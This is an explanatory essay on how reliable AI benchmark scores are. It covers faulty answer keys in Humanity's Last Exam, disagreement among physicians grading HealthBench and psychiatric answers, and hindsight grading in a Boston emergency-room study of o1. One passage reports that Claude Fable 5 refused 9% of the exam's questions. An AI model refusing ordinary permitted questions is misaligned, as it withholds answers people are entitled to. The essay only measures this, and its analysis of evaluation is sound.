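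Published scores are still below this ceiling. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 54.9% on an earlier version of its *Humanity's Last Exam* page. A summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools. For the 64.7% figure, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. More recent models may have come closer.

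If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and Mythos Preview matched none of them, a score of 64.7% would mean that it answered about 76% of the questions with correct keys correctly, and that wrong keys account for about 44% of its recorded mistakes. That share grows as models improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong keys stays the same.

Wrong answer keys can also affect comparisons between models with similar scores, long before any model reaches the ceiling. The scores of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 differ by about 15 questions out of 2,500, while the organizers' disagreement rate implies that about 385 are disputed.

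A model can fall short of the ceiling because it refuses questions, not only because it lacks knowledge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right.

The 84.6% figure counts every disputed key as wrong, but some may be right. If the auditors were wrong about half of the disputed keys, the ceiling would be about 92%. Auditors can also miss wrong keys, particularly if they accept a contributor's convincing but mistaken explanation. If all their objections were right but they caught only 70% of the wrong keys, the true error rate would be 22% and the ceiling 78%.

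### Repairing the answer keys

The organizers started a bug bounty after release, inviting people to report wrong keys and faulty wording. They reviewed each report themselves and consulted the question's author where appropriate. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for use once models reach the noise ceiling of the original.

FutureHouse published HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a set of 149 questions that people and its AI tools had validated. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the set can't distinguish models that differ only slightly. Using AI to select the questions may also have favoured those that are easier for AI systems to answer.

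In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole test. Outside specialists reviewed each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and internal experts compared the results. Only 668 questions passed without changes. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and other experts chose or combined these corrections to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" group, each labeled with the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

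The 73% figure is not the share of answer keys that were wrong, because many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Others corrected the question itself. For example, a chemistry problem about three protein and three lipid molecules had given wrong molecular masses, which made the equation impossible to satisfy.

The score changes give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that mattered. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the whole gain came from the revised questions, they made up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation also gives about 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models.

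A perfect answerer that failed the original version of every one of those questions would score 74% on the unrepaired test. The real maximum is probably somewhat higher, because some edits fixed only notation and the models had already matched 8–20% of the original answer keys on these questions. The uncertain group could lower it.

The higher scores do not prove that the new keys are right. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, used AI models to find suspect answers and suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but they may have favoured answers that several models agreed on. Scores would then rise even where the models shared a mistake. A fairer test would give specialists the old and new answers without telling them which was which.

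The type of fault also varied by field. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage unchanged, reviewers judged 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid, and left about 3% undecided. So qualified people could usually reach a verdict on a biology answer once they spent enough time on it. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided. This difference arose partly because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in fields where they thought experts could establish the right answer.

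Artificial Analysis has moved the original HLE to its list of legacy tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

### Finding suspect questions with statistics

Checking every question takes a great deal of expert time, so some researchers use models' results to decide which ones experts should read first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model's ability by its total score. They show that if the total really contains everything the answers reveal about ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

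P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so models that get a particular question right should tend to have higher total scores. If they tend to have lower totals, the answer key for that question may be wrong. Land and Bikel used a similar warning sign.

Truong and colleagues first tried three such statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. The statistics found the invalid questions faster than two simpler methods, but each missed some. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed evident flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The researchers also had a language model review questions and write a short justification, so an expert could start by checking its reasoning.

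If 15.4% of HLE's questions are faulty, an expert checking questions at random would need to review about 650 to find 100 faulty ones. At a hit rate of 84%, about 120 would be enough. However, 84% was the best result in the study, and HLE was not among the benchmarks named for it.

HLE also fits the method's assumptions poorly. A model could be strong in chemistry but weak in mathematics, which dominates the total score. If those were the models that answered a hard chemistry question correctly, the statistics could flag a correct answer key. Calculating totals separately for each subject would help, though some subjects have few questions.

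Low stated confidence from a model may be another sign that a question is faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points. But a model may also be unsure because a question is hard, or be confident and wrong, so confidence too can only suggest where an expert should look.

When every model misses a question, the results don't vary, and the question's correlation with total scores can't be calculated. HLE's organizers selected for such questions, so these statistics would have been of little use when the test was new. They become more useful as models improve, but a question that all models still miss may be extremely hard or may have a wrong key. A specialist has to work through it to find out which.

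## HealthBench: physicians who grade the same answer differently

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam record one correct answer per question, while tests of health advice usually rely on rubrics. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a widely used test that OpenAI released in 2025. They also graded AI answers against some of those criteria, usually two physicians per answer, so their grades show how often doctors agree about an AI system's medical advice.

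Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. Each verdict was "met" or "not met". The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one AI answer judged on one of 34 criteria, such as whether the answer refers the user to emergency care when needed. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, and none had more than five. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

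Overall, 77% of the verdicts were "met". At that rate, chance alone would split two physicians on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. Cohen's kappa follows from the two split rates:

kappa = 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 ≈ 0.36

This estimate is approximate. Cases with three or more graders have more chances to disagree, and counting pairs of physicians instead gives a disagreement rate of 22.0% and a kappa of 0.38. The calculation also assumes that every physician passes 77% of answers. More importantly, it pools all 34 criteria. If nearly every answer meets one criterion and few meet another, two physicians will often agree even without reading the answer closely, so kappa for a typical single criterion is lower.

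### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas scored each verdict as 1 or 0 and treated it as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

They then estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from each part.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, specific to the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

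Based on the square roots of these variances, a physician's pass rate typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a criterion's by about 17.

Some of the 81.8% remainder reflects agreement between physicians rather than disagreement. The calculation has no term for the quality of each answer, so if one answer is plainly better than another, that difference is counted in the remainder even when both physicians recognize it.

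The split rate gives a rough way to separate differences between answers from disagreement between physicians. For verdicts of this kind, kappa is roughly the share of variation that two graders of the same case have in common, here about 38%. The criterion accounts for 16 of those 38 points, and differences between answers that both physicians noticed account for the other 22. That leaves about 60 of the 82 points for disagreement between physicians on the same case. Within a single criterion, the same figures give a kappa of about 22 / 84, or 0.26.

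Borgohain and Mariathas found seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but leaving out their verdicts changed the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders can't explain the disagreement. One contentious specialty doesn't explain it either. They had an AI model sort the conversations by specialty, and the split rate was 20.8% in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. Specialties differed slightly overall, but no two differed reliably from each other.

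However, the 2.4% of variation attributed to the physician covers only general leniency. A doctor who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about everything else could have an average pass rate. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of all variation, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. So physicians seem to interpret particular criteria differently, and this matters more than their general leniency.

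The analysis can't show whether physicians agree more when they grade within their own specialty. The data were anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas guessed each physician's specialty from the type of case that physician graded most often. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of the physician's cases. They found no effect, but so many of the guesses were probably wrong that they could easily have missed one. If cardiologists do agree about cardiology answers, some of the measured disagreement comes from a shortage of graders with the right specialty.

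A developer could save money by sending only the contentious cases to a third physician, but those cases are hard to identify in advance. A statistical model that used features such as answer length picked the split case 58% of the time when given one split case and one unanimous case. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study that reached 78% for a more standardized task, grading eye disease in retinal images.

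### Missing information and medical uncertainty

For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and what kind. Some questions were uncertain because the user had left out information they could have supplied, and others because medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Split rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
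| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

When a question left out information, the odds that physicians disagreed on a grade were 2.55 times as high. If a question about a drug dose doesn't give the patient's age, for example, one physician may picture an adult and the other a child, and they will grade the same answer differently. Medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer described the controversy fairly.

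Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if the cases were better written. That is probably right, but the 3% makes the possible gain look smaller than it is. The figure is low because physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information, so knowing that something is missing doesn't predict a split well. But these cases make up 40% of the table. If supplying the information lowered their split rate to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing nearly a third of the splits.

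This assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits, but the criteria may have contributed too. Among HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, physicians split most often on those about seeking context (30.0%), which naturally suit questions that leave information out.

Physicians also split mostly on middling answers. The split rate was 38.5% for answers with a pass rate below one half and 1.9% for those with a pass rate above 94%. Much of this difference is arithmetic, since an answer that nearly everyone passed can't have many splits. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the case being analyzed. The pattern remained, but it explained only about 3% of the variation.

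### What happens as AI answers improve

If physicians agree about clearly good answers, they should split less often as AI systems improve, but their verdicts may become worse at picking out the few answers that fall short. Suppose that models improve until 95% of verdicts are "met" and physicians split on only 8% of cases. Chance alone would produce splits on 9.5%, so kappa would be about 0.16, even though physicians would agree more often than they do now.

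Inconsistent grading standards may already be affecting comparisons between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects medical tests for AI, ran HealthBench on eight models ranging from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. It dropped the test because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. At least one of the three best models scored below 85 out of 100, so the scores were close together even though the leaders still had room to improve. Inconsistent standards could cause that, but so could training that teaches different models to write similar answers.

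The collaboration kept HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 clinicians' queries with a separate rubric for each case. Even the ten models that ranked highest across the collaboration's tests had scores ranging from 23.0 to 70.2 on the set's psychiatry questions. An AI judge graded the answers, so the scores don't show whether physicians would agree on the grades. Seven of the ten models did worst on criteria for gathering and clarifying information. HealthBench's physicians had disagreed most about a similar behaviour, so current models often fail to meet some of the most contentious criteria.

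Physicians don't always agree more about better answers, either. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians in China grade the same answers from 11 models, with 82,500 verdicts per group. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to matching on "met" and on "not met". GPT-5.2 had the best test score and the second-highest agreement, at 0.81. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst test score but almost the same agreement, at 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-best score, but agreement on its answers was only 0.72.

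Where agreement was low, the answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. One physician may give credit for what an answer implies, while another gives credit only for what it states. A more capable model that writes less explicitly could therefore be harder to grade. The number of physicians who graded each model also varied, so differences between graders may explain some of the differences between models.

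### Three psychiatrists with different philosophies

Which physician was grading made little difference to the average verdict in HealthBench, but it made a large difference in a study of mental health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and whether the answer respected an AI system's proper limits.

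The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then graded the answers independently, without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement was still poor on every factor by a common guideline, which treats an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40 as poor. The ICC for a single grader ranged from 0.087 for proper limits to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56.

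In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave an average score of 4.19. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and averaged 3.76. Psychiatrist C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and averaged 3.64.

The graders' scores for proper limits could be far apart. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI system and hardly any answers included one. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

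Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement is about values and that more training would not resolve it. But the rubric probably made it worse, because it combined several questions into one score, including whether the answer stated its limits, overstepped into diagnosis or recommended professional care. The description of level 2 began with "No disclaimer", so C was applying part of the text literally. If the rubric had asked separately whether the answer identified itself as AI, A and C would probably have agreed on that almost every time, though they would still have disagreed about how much it should count.

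The answers themselves may also have contributed to the low ICCs for harm. In the rubric Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for its likelihood suggest that C found most of the answers close to harmless. Answers that similar would lower the ICC by themselves. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others did.

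The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Each of the three graders had a different philosophy, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits or show how common each view is among psychiatrists. All three had trained in the United States. Each scored every answer only once, so we don't know how consistently they would repeat their own scores. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that serious disagreement can survive calibration, and say that other panels need to repeat the study.

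The format may also explain why the individual grader mattered so much more than in HealthBench. A five-point scale for empathy leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no question about one behaviour does.

### Disagreement as a fault to repair

One response is to treat disagreement as a defect in the test, and to fix it by supplying the missing patient details and replacing broad judgments with narrow ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows this approach. Its clinicians limited each criterion to a single expected or prohibited behaviour and linked every medical claim to a published source or other traceable evidence. Two independent reviewers settled disputes over the criteria.

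Narrow criteria seem to make grading more consistent. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared two AI systems and primary care physicians in ten scenarios, each performed by two patient actors. The rankings from the two performances matched closely on total scores from case-specific rubrics (0.915, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones) but poorly on more subjective qualities, such as explaining things clearly. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and it is easy to rank three contenders consistently if one is far ahead.

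The Chinese study offers larger but less direct evidence. Each of its cases had 30 criteria, many specific to that case. The two groups' macro-F1 averaged 0.77, compared with 0.57–0.73 for HealthBench's physicians, depending on the theme. The raw split rates were probably almost the same, at about 23% in the Chinese study and 22% in HealthBench. But only about half of the Chinese verdicts were "met", so chance alone would have produced splits 50% of the time, compared with 35% for HealthBench. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.54, compared with HealthBench's 0.38. The cases also differed, because Zheng and colleagues had removed those on which AI models scored well, so the better criteria may explain only part of the higher agreement.

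The strongest evidence that graders' disagreement can be reduced comes from mental health, the three psychiatrists' field. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians graded each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The three psychiatrists' agreement was 0.15 overall on the same measure.

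All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that built the test, and they received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared company culture may have inflated the agreement. Even so, the clinicians differed on about 25% of the ratings. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". The rubric made such extreme splits more likely, since a single harmful item gave the whole aspect the worst rating.

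Spring Health's rubric also settled in advance the question that had divided psychiatrists A and C. A chatbot that never reminded the user it was AI received the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians could apply that rule whether or not they thought it was right. Their agreement with each other shows that the rule was clear enough to follow, but C might still think the rule is too lenient, and A might think it is too strict.

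Better wording alone may not make physicians agree much more often on HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify its criteria as factual, procedural or value-based. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more value-based language, but a statistical model that combined this with the lengths of the criterion and the answer explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

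### Disagreement as information

Jafari and colleagues argue the opposite, that a single verdict can destroy information. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for proper limits and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In the study's rubric, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought this described the answer. A model trained on the average would learn a standard that none of the experts held.

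They also doubt that further discussion would help. With longer calibration, graders might agree only because they give way to the group. A final ruling would require someone to abandon a defensible clinical approach, and would assume that a correct score exists. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They recommend that graders state their approach before they start and that developers keep the ratings separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its users, and a chatbot could hand a conversation to a person when it reaches a subject experts disagree on.

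This is harder for a general chatbot, which has to give one reply without knowing much about who is asking. Somebody has to decide how much a missing disclaimer matters. Averaging the grades also involves that decision, but makes it harder to see. As a more modest change, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting a model's test results separately for cases on which physicians agreed and cases on which they split. Readers could then distinguish a model that made mistakes from one whose answers matched the view of a minority of physicians.

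Disagreement is much more worth keeping when experts hold stable views than when they are inconsistent. Neither HealthBench nor the psychiatrists' study had graders judge the same case twice, which would have helped distinguish stable views from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within individual physicians could account for 20–40% of the case-specific remainder, but they base this on pathologists rereading biopsy slides, a rather different task.

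Preserving disagreement also requires more graders than HealthBench usually had. When two physicians disagree, their two grades aren't enough to tell whether the profession is evenly divided or one of them holds a view that only one physician in twenty shares.

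## The Boston emergency room study: doctors grading a model that outperformed doctors

In a study at a Boston hospital, physicians graded an AI model that diagnosed patients better than other physicians did. Unlike HealthBench's physicians, who had no way to find out which of them was right about an answer, these graders could check the model's diagnoses against what had turned out to be wrong with each patient. The study was the last of six experiments reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026).

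The first five experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and the emergency room experiment used o1, from December 2024. Newer models have long since replaced both. The "Physicians" column includes attending physicians (fully trained doctors) and, in some experiments, trainees. In the probability experiment, it also includes 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

| Experiment | Model | Physicians | Agreement between the model's graders |
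|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 143 difficult published cases | Listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% | Did worse on the 101 cases they had also attempted | 84%, kappa 0.66 |
| Explaining the reasoning in 20 teaching cases, at four stages each | Perfect score on 78 of 80 | Perfect score on 28 of 80 | 99%, kappa 0.89 |
| Deciding how to manage 5 patients | Median score 89% | Median score 34% | kappa 0.71 |
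| Diagnostic reasoning on 6 unpublished cases | Median score 97% | Median score 74% | kappa 0.42 |
| Estimating the probability of disease in 5 cases | Slightly better than GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more widely | No graders needed |
| Diagnosing 76 emergency room patients | 67.1% to 81.6% | 50.0% to 78.9% | 54%, kappa 0.51 |

The model's lead on the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant. The probability estimates needed no graders because Brodeur and colleagues compared them with ranges from the medical literature.

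### The emergency room experiment

Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients who had been admitted from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to a medical ward or intensive care. They took the text of each patient's record after triage by a nurse, after evaluation by an emergency physician, and on admission. At each point, o1, the older model GPT-4o, and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five possible diagnoses.

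Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. They used the Bond score, which gives 5 to a list that contains the exact diagnosis and 0 to a list with nothing close to it. A list counted as correct if it scored 4 or 5. The patient counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
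| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the two physicians by nine and thirteen patients. At admission, it was only two patients ahead of Physician 1, who was seven ahead of Physician 2. A comparison with just two physicians can't show where o1 would rank among physicians in general.

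Panthagani (2026), who works in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that neither physician was an emergency physician, and that internists have much less practice at diagnosing from a triage note. Both physicians came closer to o1 at admission, though only Physician 1 nearly caught up. This may be because internists regularly assess patients at that stage. Another possible reason is that the record by then included the admitting team's own assessment, so anyone could copy a diagnosis from it.

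### Grading with hindsight

The graders already knew each patient's final diagnosis, so they did not have to be better diagnosticians than o1. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), reports that before grading any lists, the two physicians each read every patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis, then met to settle their differences. A grader who knows that a patient had a blood clot in the lung, for example, only has to look for it among five entries.

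The doctors grading the answers still had to use some judgment, mainly about how close an inexact diagnosis was to the correct one. The answer key also depended on the hospital's record. If the treating doctors had missed a disease and it never came to light, the graders would have marked a model wrong for suggesting it.

Grading in hindsight also measures something slightly different from the quality of a decision. Panthagani explains that emergency physicians deliberately list conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. For a patient with chest pain, a heart attack belongs on the list even if the cause turns out to be heartburn. She would rather know how often a model misses a deadly condition. Leaving patients who went home out of the sample probably reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

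Brodeur and colleagues measured something like this in the teaching cases, using lists of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model identified a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians or GPT-4. The comparison covered only 18 cases, too few to rule out a real difference.

Without the final diagnosis, the graders would have been in much the same position as the physicians they were grading. At triage, Physician 1's list lacked the right diagnosis for 34 of the 76 patients. For at least nine of those 34, o1's list had it. A grader of similar ability would have had to recognise diagnoses they had not thought of, and also notice that o1's list was wrong for 25 patients. Two such graders might still have agreed, but that would have shown only that the lists looked sensible to internists.

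An earlier trial gives some idea of how well physicians pick out a model's good answers without an answer key. Fifty physicians, half of them using GPT-4, worked through the six unpublished cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial did not measure why. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If so, physicians might also reject correct answers when they grade a model before the final diagnosis is known. They may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never seen its best answers.

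### How well the graders agreed

The graders gave the same Bond score to 496 of 911 emergency room lists (54%) and settled the other 415 by discussion. Brodeur and colleagues report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51 and call the agreement moderate.

The kappa was probably weighted, which means it gave partial credit for near misses. If it had counted only exact matches, those two figures would imply that chance agreement was about 7%. But two graders who used the scale's five possible scores in similar proportions would match by chance at least 20% of the time, so an unweighted kappa would have been about 0.43 at most.

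Exact agreement is a stricter standard than the study needed. If one grader gave a list a 5 and the other a 4, they disagreed about the score but agreed that the list was correct. The graders must have agreed on whether a list was correct at least 54% of the time, and probably considerably more often.

Random grading errors are also unlikely to have created o1's lead. If the graders wrongly passed 10% of bad lists and failed 10% of good ones, regardless of who wrote them, a true gap of 15 percentage points would shrink to 12. But the same errors could easily reverse a two-patient difference like the one at admission.

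Graders who recognised the model's lists could have given it a lead by favouring them. To prevent this, Brodeur and colleagues used software to extract the diagnoses from each answer and a language model to spell out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error.

The graders then guessed who had written each list. One chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other chose "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. If these figures are all shares of the full set of lists, the first grader was right in about 93% of guesses and the second in about 55%, which is close to chance. So the blinding worked for most lists but perhaps not for about one in seven.

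This matters a little more because both graders were authors of the study, and one, Adam Rodman, helped to conceive and lead it. But for favouritism to produce the nine-patient gap at triage, it would have had to change the verdict on a large share of the recognised lists, and the second grader would have had to agree.

The published cases include a real example of high agreement that says little about the graders. Two physicians scored o1-preview's lists of diagnoses, and then scored its suggestions for which test to order next. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each result:

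chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

| | Lists of diagnoses | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 120 of 143 (84%) | 113 of 130 (87%) |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Implied chance agreement | 53% | 82% |
| Disagreements expected by chance | about 68 | about 23 |
| Actual disagreements | 23 | 17 |

These kappas are also weighted, so the chance figures are approximate. The physicians agreed slightly more often about the tests than about the diagnoses, but their agreement on the tests was only a little better than chance. On the diagnoses, they had about a third as many disagreements as expected by chance.

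Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a severe imbalance in the scores, since 87.5% of the test plans ended up with the top mark. The imbalance explains why kappa was low, but it doesn't show that the graders could identify the weaker plans. If each physician had marked down 13 of the 130 plans and they disagreed on 17 in total, they would have marked down only four or five of the same ones. Their 87% agreement is good evidence that most plans were acceptable, but a developer trying to fix the model's remaining mistakes would need to know which ones were not, and the agreement is only weak evidence of that.

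### The management cases

The study's most quoted result is that the model scored 89% on the management cases, while physicians with their usual resources scored 34%. Hindsight could not help the graders on these cases because the question was what to do next, and several courses of action might be sound.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had developed the five cases for a randomized trial with 92 physicians. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as web searches and medical reference sites. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview and compared the medians:

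| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with usual resources | 34% |

The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), says that an expert panel of five wrote the rubric for each case. Each panel had two generalists, two specialists in the relevant field and a member of the study team. The panels tried to include every reasonable answer, so the scores have no pass mark. A physician who scored 34% had covered about a third of the answers the panel listed, and had not necessarily managed the patient badly.

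Goh and colleagues published one case in full. In it, a 72-year-old woman has short, symptomless episodes of an irregular heart rhythm after gallbladder surgery. The 23-point rubric gives two points for recommending a blood thinner and two for considering the patient's preferences. Nine of the points come from lists where credit is capped. For example, one list has five factors that might affect the decision, and an answer gets one point for each factor it names, up to three.

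A physician who scored 21 also ordered two blood tests for heart damage and strain, which didn't affect the score because the rubric doesn't mention them. GPT-4 justified its choice of blood thinner partly by citing stage II kidney disease, although the case description doesn't say the patient has kidney disease. The rubric doesn't deduct points for inventing a diagnosis.

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* by allenlimd, argued that this kind of scoring favours whoever writes the longest list. In another management case, about unexplained weight loss, the first question has 22 items worth up to 19 points. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food, and no item subtracts points. One later question gives zero for clinically wrong antibiotic decisions, but that doesn't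 lower the total.

The letter's best example is a patient from the published cases who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and the graders scored the plan as "helpful", one step below the top mark. A real patient would have had to undergo those tests, and someone would have had to pay for them. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Higher costs don't prove that the extra tests were unnecessary, but a rubric without deductions could not show whether they were.

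Goh and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They wrote that some established examinations of clinical skill also give credit for right answers without penalizing wrong ones, and that they had limited the points for each question to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. They also had answers rated for potential harm, and found severe harm in 7.7% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 and 7.5% from those without it. These ratings did not cover o1-preview's answers.

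They also tested the effect of response length. Among the physicians, each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. They had conceded in the preprint that wordiness alone might explain the benefit.

At 0.3 points per 100 characters, a 55-point gap would require about 18,000 extra characters per case, or roughly 3,000 words, so length alone is unlikely to explain all of o1-preview's lead. However, that rate comes from physicians' answers, and a model that systematically lists tests and risk factors may gain many more points per character than a physician who writes more about the same idea.

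In the published case, GPT-4 answered most questions in a sentence or two and wrote less than the high-scoring physician. Its low score of 42% is therefore what we would expect if the letter's argument is right, and it doesn't settle whether a language model gains from this rubric just by being a language model.

This objection applies less to the emergency room results because each list could have at most five diagnoses, though a physician who listed only three would still have had fewer chances to include the right one.

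The letter also objected that five of the six experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier studies. For the management cases, different people graded the physicians and the model. Goh and colleagues' graders did not know whether a physician had used GPT-4, while the later study's graders saw only o1-preview's answers. More lenient grading could have added some points to the model's score, but hardly 55, given how well the graders within each study agreed. The later graders could have checked for leniency by scoring a sample of the physicians' old answers mixed in with the model's.

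Deductions would be harder to add because a panel would have to decide in advance which tests were needless for each patient, and specialists often disagree about that. Spring Health's rubric for suicide risk did penalize harmful content, but this led to more extreme splits between clinicians.

### Physicians who had GPT-4's help

Physicians with GPT-4 got 41%, no better than GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, an outside expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, suggested that doctors may therefore be unconsciously deferring to the model's answer. If so, they would make poor graders, because their verdicts would not be independent of the model.

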